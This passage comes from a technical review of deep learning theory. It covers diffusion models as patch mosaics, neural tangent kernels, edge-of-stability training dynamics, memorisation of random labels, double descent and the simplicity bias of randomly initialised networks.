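The closest thing to a quantitative prediction from architecture concerns networks that generate images rather than classify them, so it bears only indirectly on recognition.

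A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an image x with random noise to give

φ = √ᾱ x + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise,

where ᾱ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases, and the network learns to estimate what was added. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. For a finite training set, the best possible estimate of the clean image has an exact formula:

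Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖φ − √ᾱ xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ)).

This is an average of the training images xᵢ, weighted by how likely each is to have produced φ. If one image has slightly more weight than the others, φ moves towards it, which increases its weight further, until φ becomes an exact copy of that image. A diffusion model that achieved its training objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images, but real diffusion models generate new ones.

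Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain the new pictures with two restrictions. The network's output at a pixel depends only on a window of P by P pixels around it, and the same rule applies at every position. The best estimate under these restrictions also has a formula. For each pixel it is

Σₚ wₚ p(0), with wₚ proportional to exp(−‖φ_window − √ᾱ p‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ)).

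The sum runs over every P-by-P patch p of every training image, and p(0) is the patch's central pixel. Each pixel now has its own weights, so distant regions can match different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel of the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles that pixel's surroundings. They call such an image a patch mosaic.

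In the simplest example, the training set consists of one all-black and one all-white image. The unrestricted formula can produce only those two images. The formula restricted to 3-by-3 windows can produce any image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. These include images made of vertical stripes that are each at least two pixels wide, so the number of possible images grows exponentially with image width.

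The formula needs no training, but it needs a window size, which Kamb and Ganguli could not derive. At each noise level, they ran the formula with a range of window sizes and chose the one whose output best matched a trained network's. The windows were wide at the start of generation and shrank to 3 by 3 for the last steps. The theory therefore takes a short schedule of window sizes from the network it is meant to predict.

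They then started the formula and the trained network from the same noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel, for 100 starts per network. One network was a small ResNet, a stack of convolutional layers with a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels. The other was a UNet, which shrinks and re-enlarges the image internally, so its receptive field covers the whole picture. The table gives the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, for this formula and for the unrestricted formula, which only copies training images.

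| Training images | Network | Local theory | Copying formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| MNIST digits | UNet | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | UNet | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | UNet | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA faces | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CelebA faces | UNet | 0.85 | 0.55 |
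| CIFAR-10 photographs | UNet with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The paper's text gives an agreement of 0.90 for the ResNet on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, slightly below the values in its table. Either figure is remarkable for individual pictures, though less impressive on FashionMNIST, where even the copying formula reaches 0.80, than on CIFAR-10, where copying does badly.

The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Both generate trousers with three legs because the windows late in the process are less than about five pixels wide, too narrow for the number of legs elsewhere to affect a region that is turning into a leg.

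The rule that all positions are alike failed for the UNet on CelebA faces. Comparing each window only with patches from the same position raised the match from 0.85 to 0.90, possibly because eyes and mouths occupy similar places in every picture. The theory failed most on a UNet with attention layers, for which Kamb and Ganguli reused the window sizes from the CIFAR-10 ResNet and got a match of 0.77. In the largest of three rough groups of outputs, this network produced a coherent object that still strongly resembled the predicted mosaic, often as if someone had cut the object out of the mosaic and smoothed the background. The theory accounts for the mosaic but not for the object, which matters most for recognition.

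### Whether locality comes from the network or the images

Each output of the UNet without attention could depend on the whole image, but the network still behaved as though it had small windows, so its architecture can't have forced it to be local. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) report results that support the same conclusion in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained pairs of UNets on separate sets of 80-by-80-pixel face images, then had both networks in each pair generate images from the same noise. With 100 or fewer faces per set, each network reproduced its own training images almost exactly. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble either network's training images.

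Evidently, the function that these networks learn from 100,000 faces hardly depends on which faces they were. Without a strong inductive bias, the curse of dimensionality would make that impossible. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for this bias by examining how a trained network responds to small changes in a noisy image. Near any image, the network splits the input into a set of patterns, keeps some and suppresses the rest. The patterns were waves that followed the contours in the picture and filled its smooth regions.

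To find out whether the waves came from the network or from the faces, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a single disk that varied only in position, size and the brightness of disk and background. These pictures have five degrees of freedom, so with little noise the ideal denoiser would keep five patterns. The network kept those five, but it also kept extra waves along the disk's edge and in the background, which made its denoising worse. Because the extra waves were harmful, they are good evidence of a bias built into the network or its training. The researchers also shuffled the pixels of all the faces in the same way, and performance fell substantially. They suspect that convolution produces the waves and that the nonlinear units adapt them to contours, but they have not derived this formally.

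Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute the locality itself to the images. Their method, as *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes it, replaces the square windows with neighbourhoods from a Wiener filter, the best linear method for removing noise from data with known pairwise correlations. The filter splits an image into its principal components and multiplies each by a factor proportional to

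ᾱλ / (ᾱλ + 1 − ᾱ),

where λ is the component's variance. In photographs, slow gradients have the largest variance. Under heavy noise they are almost all that gets through, and estimating a slow gradient at one pixel means averaging over a wide area. As the noise vanishes, every factor approaches 1 and the filter simply copies each pixel. Neighbourhoods therefore shrink during generation even without any convolution, which would explain the schedule that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure. The network's design still matters, though, as the extra waves in the disk experiment suggest.

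There is a more basic obstacle to extending this approach to classifiers. Adding random noise to a training image can produce any grid of numbers, however improbably, so the denoising objective defines a best output for every possible input. A classifier's loss depends only on its outputs for the training images. Even with locality and weight sharing, many settings of the weights fit those images equally well but give different outputs for new ones, and the architecture alone doesn't determine which of these settings gradient descent will reach.

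## Why gradient descent reaches a good fit

Each step of gradient descent depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so training could stall wherever the slope is zero, even if the loss there is high.

Even a network with just two weights can have a point where the slope of the loss is zero but the fit is not the best possible. Suppose the input is always 1, the network multiplies it by a and then by b, and the correct output is 1. The loss is then ½(ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 0.5. If the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, the halfway point could never be worse than both ends, and any point with zero slope would be a best fit. Instead, (0, 0) is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Larger networks have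 vast numbers of saddle points, and they can also have valleys whose lowest point is well above the best achievable loss.

In the worst case, finding the best weights is computationally hard. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that even approximately minimising the squared error of a single max(0, x) unit is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists think none exists. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that training in general is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

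These theorems allow for data chosen to make training hard and for networks too small to fit it. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, 2018) proves another hardness result, but also shows that an efficient algorithm can fit the data exactly once the first hidden layer is wide enough. This doesn't establish that gradient descent can do the same. In practice, though, gradient descent usually brings large networks to nearly zero training loss, even on random labels, so the explanation can't depend on the labels being related to the images.

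### Very wide networks

The most general proof of convergence relies on a network being almost linear in its weights near the starting point θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the vector of rates at which the output for image x changes with each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights, though still a complicated function of the image. If it holds throughout training, the squared loss is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the weights.

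Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what happens by following the network's outputs instead of its weights. A step that changes the output for image x′ also changes the output for image x, by an amount proportional to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

This measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. For the two-weight network it is simply a² + b². If uᵢ is the output for training image i and yᵢ is the correct value, then under very small steps on the squared loss

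duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)(yⱼ − uⱼ).

Each training image changes the output for image i in proportion to its own remaining error and its similarity to image i. If K stays constant, the equation has an exact solution. The errors on the training set split into separate patterns, the eigenvectors of the matrix of K values, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). After one unit of time, a pattern with λ = 2 has shrunk to 14% of its original size and one with λ = 0.1 to 90%. If every eigenvalue is positive, all the errors shrink towards zero. Saddle points don't interfere, because the loss is a convex function of the outputs and, with K constant, the outputs can always move towards the labels.

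The trained network then performs kernel regression. Its output for a new image x is its starting output plus Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training images xᵢ. The coefficients cᵢ make the output equal the correct label on every training image.

It remains to show that K stays nearly constant. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, did this for a network with one hidden layer of m units and the output

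(1/√m) Σ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x),

where each aᵣ is a fixed random sign and training changes only the wᵣ. The kernel for two images is their inner product multiplied by the fraction of units that are active on both. With random starting weights and many units, this fraction is close to its expected value, and the smallest eigenvalue is positive provided that no two images are multiples of each other.

Because of the factor 1/√m, each unit has little influence on the output, so its gradient is small. Together, the units can remove the whole error while each moves a distance on the order of 1/√m. Such a small move can switch a unit on or off for an image only if its weighted sum was already close to zero, which is true of few units. The kernel therefore hardly changes. However, the moves are small only if the error shrinks quickly, which in turn requires a stable kernel. Du and colleagues avoid this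 circularity by considering the first moment at which the kernel could have drifted too far. Until then the error was shrinking exponentially, so the weights can't have moved far enough to cause the drift.

The proof requires a width on the order of n⁶ for n training examples. For ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, that is about 3 × 10³⁶ units, and other factors make it larger. Du and colleagues used the simplest probability bounds and expected that better ones would reduce the required width. Jacot and colleagues' result covers networks of any depth, but only in the limit of infinite width.

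Practical networks might still behave like infinitely wide ones. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, reported excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linear approximations. But *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) points out that the 2019 paper's wide convolutional network seems to have finished training below 80% accuracy on its training images, and that a gap was opening by then between its test accuracy and that of its linear approximation.

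### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that near-linearity depends on the scale of a model's output and has little to do with whether the model is a neural network. If the output of almost any model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, the weights have to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same outputs. Over such a short distance, the model is nearly linear. This is called lazy training, in which the weights barely move and the internal features stay as they were, whereas in rich training the features change to suit the data.

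The two-weight network can do either, depending on where it starts. From (a, b) = (10, 0), b only has to rise to about 0.1, and the kernel a² + b² stays at about 100. From (0.1, 0), both weights have to grow to about 1, and the kernel rises from 0.01 to 2.

Width makes a network lazy only if the output is divided by √m, as in the proof. Dividing by m instead makes each unit move much further, so the features change however wide the network is. For this case, Chizat and colleagues cite a separate proof that training a two-layer network reaches the best possible loss in the limit of infinite width if the starting weights are varied enough. That proof doesn't cover deep networks of finite size. Laziness alone isn't enough for a good fit. Chizat and colleagues prove that a lazy model with too few weights generally settles in a local minimum, and better weights may exist further from the start.

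"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" tested whether lazy training could explain success on images by training widened versions of two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at different output scales. The lazy versions had much lower test accuracy than the non-lazy ones. Because the lazy and non-lazy versions of each network had the same architecture, this is the clearest evidence that practical networks benefit from leaving the lazy regime.

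Another approach is to compute the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and use it directly. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, 2019) gives an efficient way to compute this kernel exactly. According to *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019), the best such kernel reached about 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the kernels were within 6 to 7 percentage points of the corresponding finite networks. A related kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer learns, matched AlexNet at 89% with an added pooling step and mirrored training images.

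*Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) gives a closer comparison, again with a fixed kernel that isn't strictly an NTK. With mirrored images added to the training set, the kernel scored 89.8% and a convolutional network of the same architecture scored 93.4%. The network reached 96.0% when the training images were also altered in other ways. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues expanded the training set twentyfold with altered images and scored 91.2%, which was then the record for a pure kernel method.

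Fixed kernels classify small photographs surprisingly well, but not as well as the network. The kernel's accuracy is 89.8% and the network's is 93.4%, so the kernel makes about one and a half times as many mistakes. The lazy-training proof shows that a certain kind of network will fit its training data, but that kind learns less well than the networks people use.

### Steps that should be too large

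The differential equations above also assume very small steps, but practical training uses steps larger than classical theory allows. On a loss of ½cx², where c is the curvature, the slope is cx and each step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηc. If c exceeds 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, so x jumps across the minimum and lands further away each time. With a step size of 0.1, the limit on c is 20. A curvature of 25 gives a multiplier of −1.5, and after ten steps x is about 58 times as far from the minimum as it started.

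The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction, and its largest value is called the sharpness (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). One would expect training to work only if the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the step size.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at each step. In one experiment, they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness climbed to the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training recovered instead of diverging. The loss kept falling over the long run, with frequent short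 rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call the initial rise in sharpness progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on text.

Avoiding the edge of stability would take many more training steps. In an approximation of training with infinitely small steps, the sharpness for a standard convolutional network on the full CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009, so it would take at least 16,622 steps to reach 99% training accuracy. With a step size of 0.16, far above that limit, it took 329 steps.

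In another experiment, cutting the step size partway through training raised the limit on sharpness from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new limit. Something in the loss keeps increasing the sharpness, and large steps limit how far it rises.

### How training avoids blowing up

Damian and colleagues, in *Self-Stabilization* (2022), identified a feedback loop that holds the curvature down. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x from their average position along the sharpest direction u, and let S be the sharpness. The slope of the loss there is approximately

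∇L + xS u + ½x² ∇S,

with L, S and their slopes all taken at the average position. The middle term produces the swinging and changes sign from one side of the valley to the other. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides, and since gradient descent moves against the slope, it always pushes towards lower sharpness. Classical analyses leave this term out because they approximate the loss as a quadratic, whose curvature is constant.

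In the two-weight network, the sharpness at a perfect fit is a² + b², so (1, 1) is a much flatter fit than (5, 0.2). Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so any error makes the two weights more equal in size. If training starts from a = 5 and b = 0.21 with a step size η of 0.1, the sharpness is about 25, above the limit of 20, so the error changes sign at every step and grows by about half each time. After 12 steps the loss has risen from 0.001 to more than 8, but the weights have become much more balanced. The swings then die out, and training settles on a perfect fit with a sharpness of about 12.8.

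Real networks finish training with curvature much closer to the limit of 2/η. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that simple problems often leave a larger gap, and they construct a function for which they prove that training ends with curvature just below 2/η. In a network, progressive sharpening closes the gap by raising the curvature again after each drop.

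### A smooth path with a curvature penalty

The swings themselves are hard to predict, especially when several directions reach the limit and interact. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore describe only the average path of the weights. Over many swings, the middle term above averages to zero and the last one does not. If just one direction is unstable, the average path follows

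dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ² ∇S],

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The second term acts as a penalty on sharpness. Its strength follows from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η, because only one value exactly cancels the upward push from the loss:

σ² = 2(∇S · −∇L) / ‖∇S‖².

The formula has no adjustable constants. On a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, it accurately predicted the size of the swings, and the weights stayed close to the predicted path for thousands of steps. The path without the penalty kept drifting further from the weights. A more general version of the formula handles any number of unstable directions. The derivation is informal, so the main evidence for the formula is these numerical matches, which hold across several architectures.

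The central flow also explains how the loss can fall in the long run while often rising from one step to the next. With the value of σ² above, the penalty removes only the part of the downhill direction that would increase the sharpness. The rest still points downhill or is zero, so the loss along the average path can't rise.

The loss could still stop falling too early. If at some point it could only be reduced by increasing sharpness, the average path would stall. Neither self-stabilisation nor the central flow rules this out. They explain why large steps don't wreck training, but not why training ends with nearly zero loss.

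The central flow also applies only to full-batch training, whereas AlexNet and its successors were trained on small batches. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness under SGD didn't settle at any predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches both kept it lower.

### Why the curvature rises

Nobody has a general explanation of progressive sharpening. In the two-weight network, the effect of changing a is proportional to b, and vice versa, so the weights amplify each other as they grow. When training starts from (0.1, 0) and takes tiny steps, the sharpness falls from 1 to about 0.5 and then rises to 2. Simon and colleagues report that there are proofs of sharpening for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) adds a proof for a very small nonlinear classifier with suitable starting weights.

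It isn't clear that sharpening in these cases has the same cause as in ordinary networks. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) traces a different kind of sharpening to uneven noise in the labels, using a linear model that doesn't reproduce the edge of stability. Sharpness also doesn't always keep rising. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), the sharpness of networks trained on images altered to fool them rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend.

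In the 2021 experiments, wider networks showed less sharpening, and in the infinitely wide lazy limit there is none, because the curvature hardly changes. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) therefore treats sharpening as closely tied to feature learning. If that is right, the existing convergence proof works by excluding the changes that make practical networks better at recognising images and harder to analyse.

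Early in training, before the sharpness reaches its limit, gradient descent often stays close to the path that infinitely small steps would take. Theory cannot guarantee even this, because the known bounds on the distance between the two paths grow exponentially with time.

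## Why networks that can memorise still generalise

A network can reach nearly zero training loss by learning what dogs look like, or merely by storing the label of each training image.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary image networks can fit their training data purely by memorising it. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with one of the ten classes drawn at random, then trained several networks with the same settings used for the true labels. The random labels are unrelated to the images, so no network can predict the labels of new images better than chance. The table gives the results without regularisation, a term for any technique added to training to discourage overfitting. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training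 images.

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.8% | 100.0% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. The networks could even fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories, although nobody had tuned it for the task. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks were evidently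 learning from the true labels while memorising the random ones.

Regularisation can't explain why the network generalises from true labels but not from random ones. The small Inception network reached 89.1% test accuracy on true labels when trained with randomly cropped images and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Without them, its accuracy was only about three points lower.

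Memorising takes few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs for n images of d numbers each. One way is to start with a weighted sum a·x, which takes d weights, chosen so that no two images get the same value. The hidden units compute max(0, a·x − bⱼ), with one threshold bⱼ just below each image's value. The image with the lowest value then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. Setting the n output weights in that order therefore corrects one more image each time without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this takes 103,072 weights, far fewer than the 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

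*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained to memorise random labels still learn properties of the images. This training sometimes helped when the networks were then trained on real labels, and sometimes hurt because their later layers had specialised.

### Why the usual bounds fail

Classical learning theory limits the generalisation gap, the difference between a function's error on the training examples and its error on new examples from the same source. For a finite set H of functions and n examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the set has a gap of at most

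√[ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ].

A small set of functions is unlikely to contain one that fits the data by luck, so a good fit is evidence of a good function. For infinite sets, other measures of richness replace ln|H|. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. Another is the Rademacher complexity, the average agreement between random ±1 labels and the function in the set that matches them best. The random-label experiment measures Rademacher complexity almost directly and suggests a value near the maximum of 1, which makes the resulting bound useless.

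The failure extends to any bound that depends only on what a network could fit. Such a bound is the same for true and random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of zero and a test error of 90%, so a valid bound on the gap between them must be at least 90 percentage points. With the true labels, the training error was again zero, so the bound can guarantee only that the network does no worse than guessing, although its actual test error was 14%.

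SGD itself found the fits to the random labels, so the set of functions it can reach is not small, even if it is only part of what the network can represent. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make this argument in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They also point out that the classical theorems remain true. A guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires a small set of functions, but a learner with a large set can still do well on particular sources, depending on which of the many perfect fits it chooses.

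### The fit that training chooses

In a linear model one can work out the choice by hand. Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, x = (2, 1) with the correct output y = 5. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits it exactly, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (2, 1). The loss is ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 5)², and its slope is

(2w₁ + w₂ − 5) × (2, 1).

The slope is always a multiple of the example, so if training starts from (0, 0), the weights can only move along the line through (2, 1). With a step size of 0.1, they go to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), and approach (2, 1), halving the error each time.

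This is the smallest of the infinitely many exact fits. They all have the form (2 + t, 1 − 2t), with a squared length of 5 + 5t², which is lowest at t = 0. The loss has no term that penalises large weights. The preference for small weights comes from the starting point and the update rule, so researchers call it an implicit bias. From a different starting point, the weights end at the exact fit nearest to that point. With more examples, gradient descent from zero still finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution.

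Whether that solution generalises depends on the correct weights. If they are (2, 1), one example was enough to find them. If they are (0, 5), the model outputs 1 for the new input (0, 1) when it should output 5.

Classifiers trained on the loss −ln p behave differently, because no finite weights bring that loss to zero. Once a linear classifier separates two classes, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss further. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights still converges. As *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) summarises their result, gradient descent selects the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

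An example with a score of m in favour of the correct class contributes about e⁻ᵐ to the slope of the loss, so an example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence as one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary determine almost all of its further movement, and the boundary moves away from them. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists several later works that find large-margin solutions under this kind of loss. It also lists results for linear networks in which gradient descent favours weight matrices of low rank, meaning ones built from few independent patterns.

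### Double descent

Textbook statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains weights. The error first falls because the model captures more of the real pattern, then rises because the model also fits noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the curve beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training data exactly. The test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again. They observed this pattern, called double descent, in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles of models. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

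Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are 100 examples with noisy outputs, each with d independent Gaussian inputs, and when many solutions fit the examples exactly, the model uses the minimum-norm one. On average, the noise then adds d/(99 − d) times its variance to the squared test error when d is at most 98, and 100/(d − 101) times its variance when d is at least 102.

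| Inputs (d) | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 inputs there is exactly one perfect fit, and it has to reproduce all the noise, often with huge weights that nearly cancel on the training examples but not elsewhere. With 1,000 inputs there are infinitely many perfect fits, and the smallest of them spreads the noise thinly over many weights.

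The extra inputs also make the model miss part of the signal, because the minimum-norm solution can recover only the part of the true weights that lies in directions spanned by the examples. With 1,000 equally strong inputs, that part has on average a tenth of the true weights' squared length, so the model misses most of the signal. A perfect fit to noisy data therefore does little harm only under special conditions. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out these conditions for linear regression in 2020 and called such a fit benign overfitting.

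Roughly, the inputs must have a few strong directions that contain the signal and a very large number of weak ones. The minimum-norm solution fits the signal through the strong directions, where small weights have large effects, and the noise through the weak ones. There are so many weak directions that each example's combination of them is nearly at right angles to every other example's, so the model can fit the noise in one example's output while barely affecting its predictions elsewhere. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, later work by Bartlett and others describes the learned function as a simple part that predicts plus a "spiky" part that memorises.

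It isn't clear how far this picture applies to trained image networks. In the experiments with partly random labels, overfitting was at best partly benign, since every increase in label noise raised the test error.

### Simple functions from random weights

Chris Mingard and colleagues at Oxford University looked for the bias in the network itself, before any training. The Nature Communications version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, published in January 2025, studies functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The group set the weights of a ten-layer fully connected network at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured its complexity K with a Lempel-Ziv method, which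 gives low values to repetitive strings.

A given simple function came up far more often than a given complex one, with a probability that fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2ᴷ, so these effects cancel, and the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. Choosing functions uniformly at random would instead almost always give a very complex one.

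To test whether this bias matters for generalisation, the researchers weakened it by replacing max(0, x) with tanh and using larger random weights. The network still produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more often than the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that this wasn't enough to make simple functions more likely overall. If a function's probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), where K is its complexity in bits, functions with 100 more bits of complexity would together be about 1,000 times as likely.

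Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

They could also predict the complexity of the functions that training found. If functions of complexity K have an error of at least ε(K), the prediction for m training examples is

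P(K | examples) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))ᵐ.

The first factor is the probability that random weights give complexity K. The second is the probability that a function with that error gets every training example right, which is about 1 in 850 for an error of 10% and 64 examples. The predicted distributions closely matched those from 1,000 runs of a variant of SGD, although the formula does not include gradient descent.

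The evidence on images is weaker. The researchers trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and the test error rose with larger starting weights, as the theory predicts. On MNIST, a rough measure of how densely the network's decision boundaries are packed rose too. But they couldn't calculate the second factor for images, so they had no quantitative prediction to test. Larger starting weights also push these networks into a chaotic regime, which could hurt generalisation for reasons unrelated to simplicity. And the paper tries to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise much better than others.

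Not all neural networks prefer simple functions. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), each architecture favours a particular level of complexity. Networks with max(0, x) units favour low complexity, and they generalise when the target function has similarly low complexity. Damien Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that this bias towards simplicity is nearly optimal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other data.

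### Does the bias come from SGD or the architecture?

The volume hypothesis is that most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, so it hardly matters how one finds them. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by drawing weights at random until a network labelled every training example correctly, a procedure they called "guess and check". They reported that the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD, and concluded that SGD contributes little to generalisation.

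Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to a poor choice of starting weights. For each method, they collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that fitted 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. The original weights were so large that the loss was already tiny once the network labelled the training images correctly, so training practically stopped while the decision boundary was still close to those images. Rescaling doesn't help guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which label the network chooses.

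The random networks were still far better than chance, so the architecture itself provides a useful bias. But the error was about 4% with SGD, compared with about 17% for the random networks. Peleg and Hein also found that making the networks wider improved SGD's results and hardly affected guess and check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Adding layers made both methods worse.

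Guess and check can't show how much SGD contributes on realistic training sets, because it would take too many tries. A random labelling agrees with 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries, and with 1,000 labels about once in 10³⁰¹. Randomly sampled networks match the labels more often than random labellings do, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compared SGD with random sampling for three architectures on two datasets and found that SGD's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. The 16-image experiment may therefore exaggerate what SGD contributes.

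Another approach is to estimate the volume of weight space in which networks behave like a given trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) found that this volume was smaller for networks deliberately trained to generalise badly. That result fits the volume hypothesis but doesn't test any precise version of it.

Theory so far covers only simplified models. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analyses matrix factorisation, a model related to linear networks, and finds that random fits generalise better with greater depth but not with greater width. Peleg and Hein's experiments agree with the result for width but not the one for depth. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) tested its theorem about random exact fits on deep linear networks that learn from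 another linear network, a much simpler task than recognising photographs.

The random choice of batches, at least, seems unnecessary for generalisation. Wilson cites a 2021 experiment by Jonas Geiping and colleagues in which full-batch gradient descent did nearly as well as SGD on large residual networks, although Peleg and Hein note that it needed explicit regularisation to do so.

### Bounds for compressible networks

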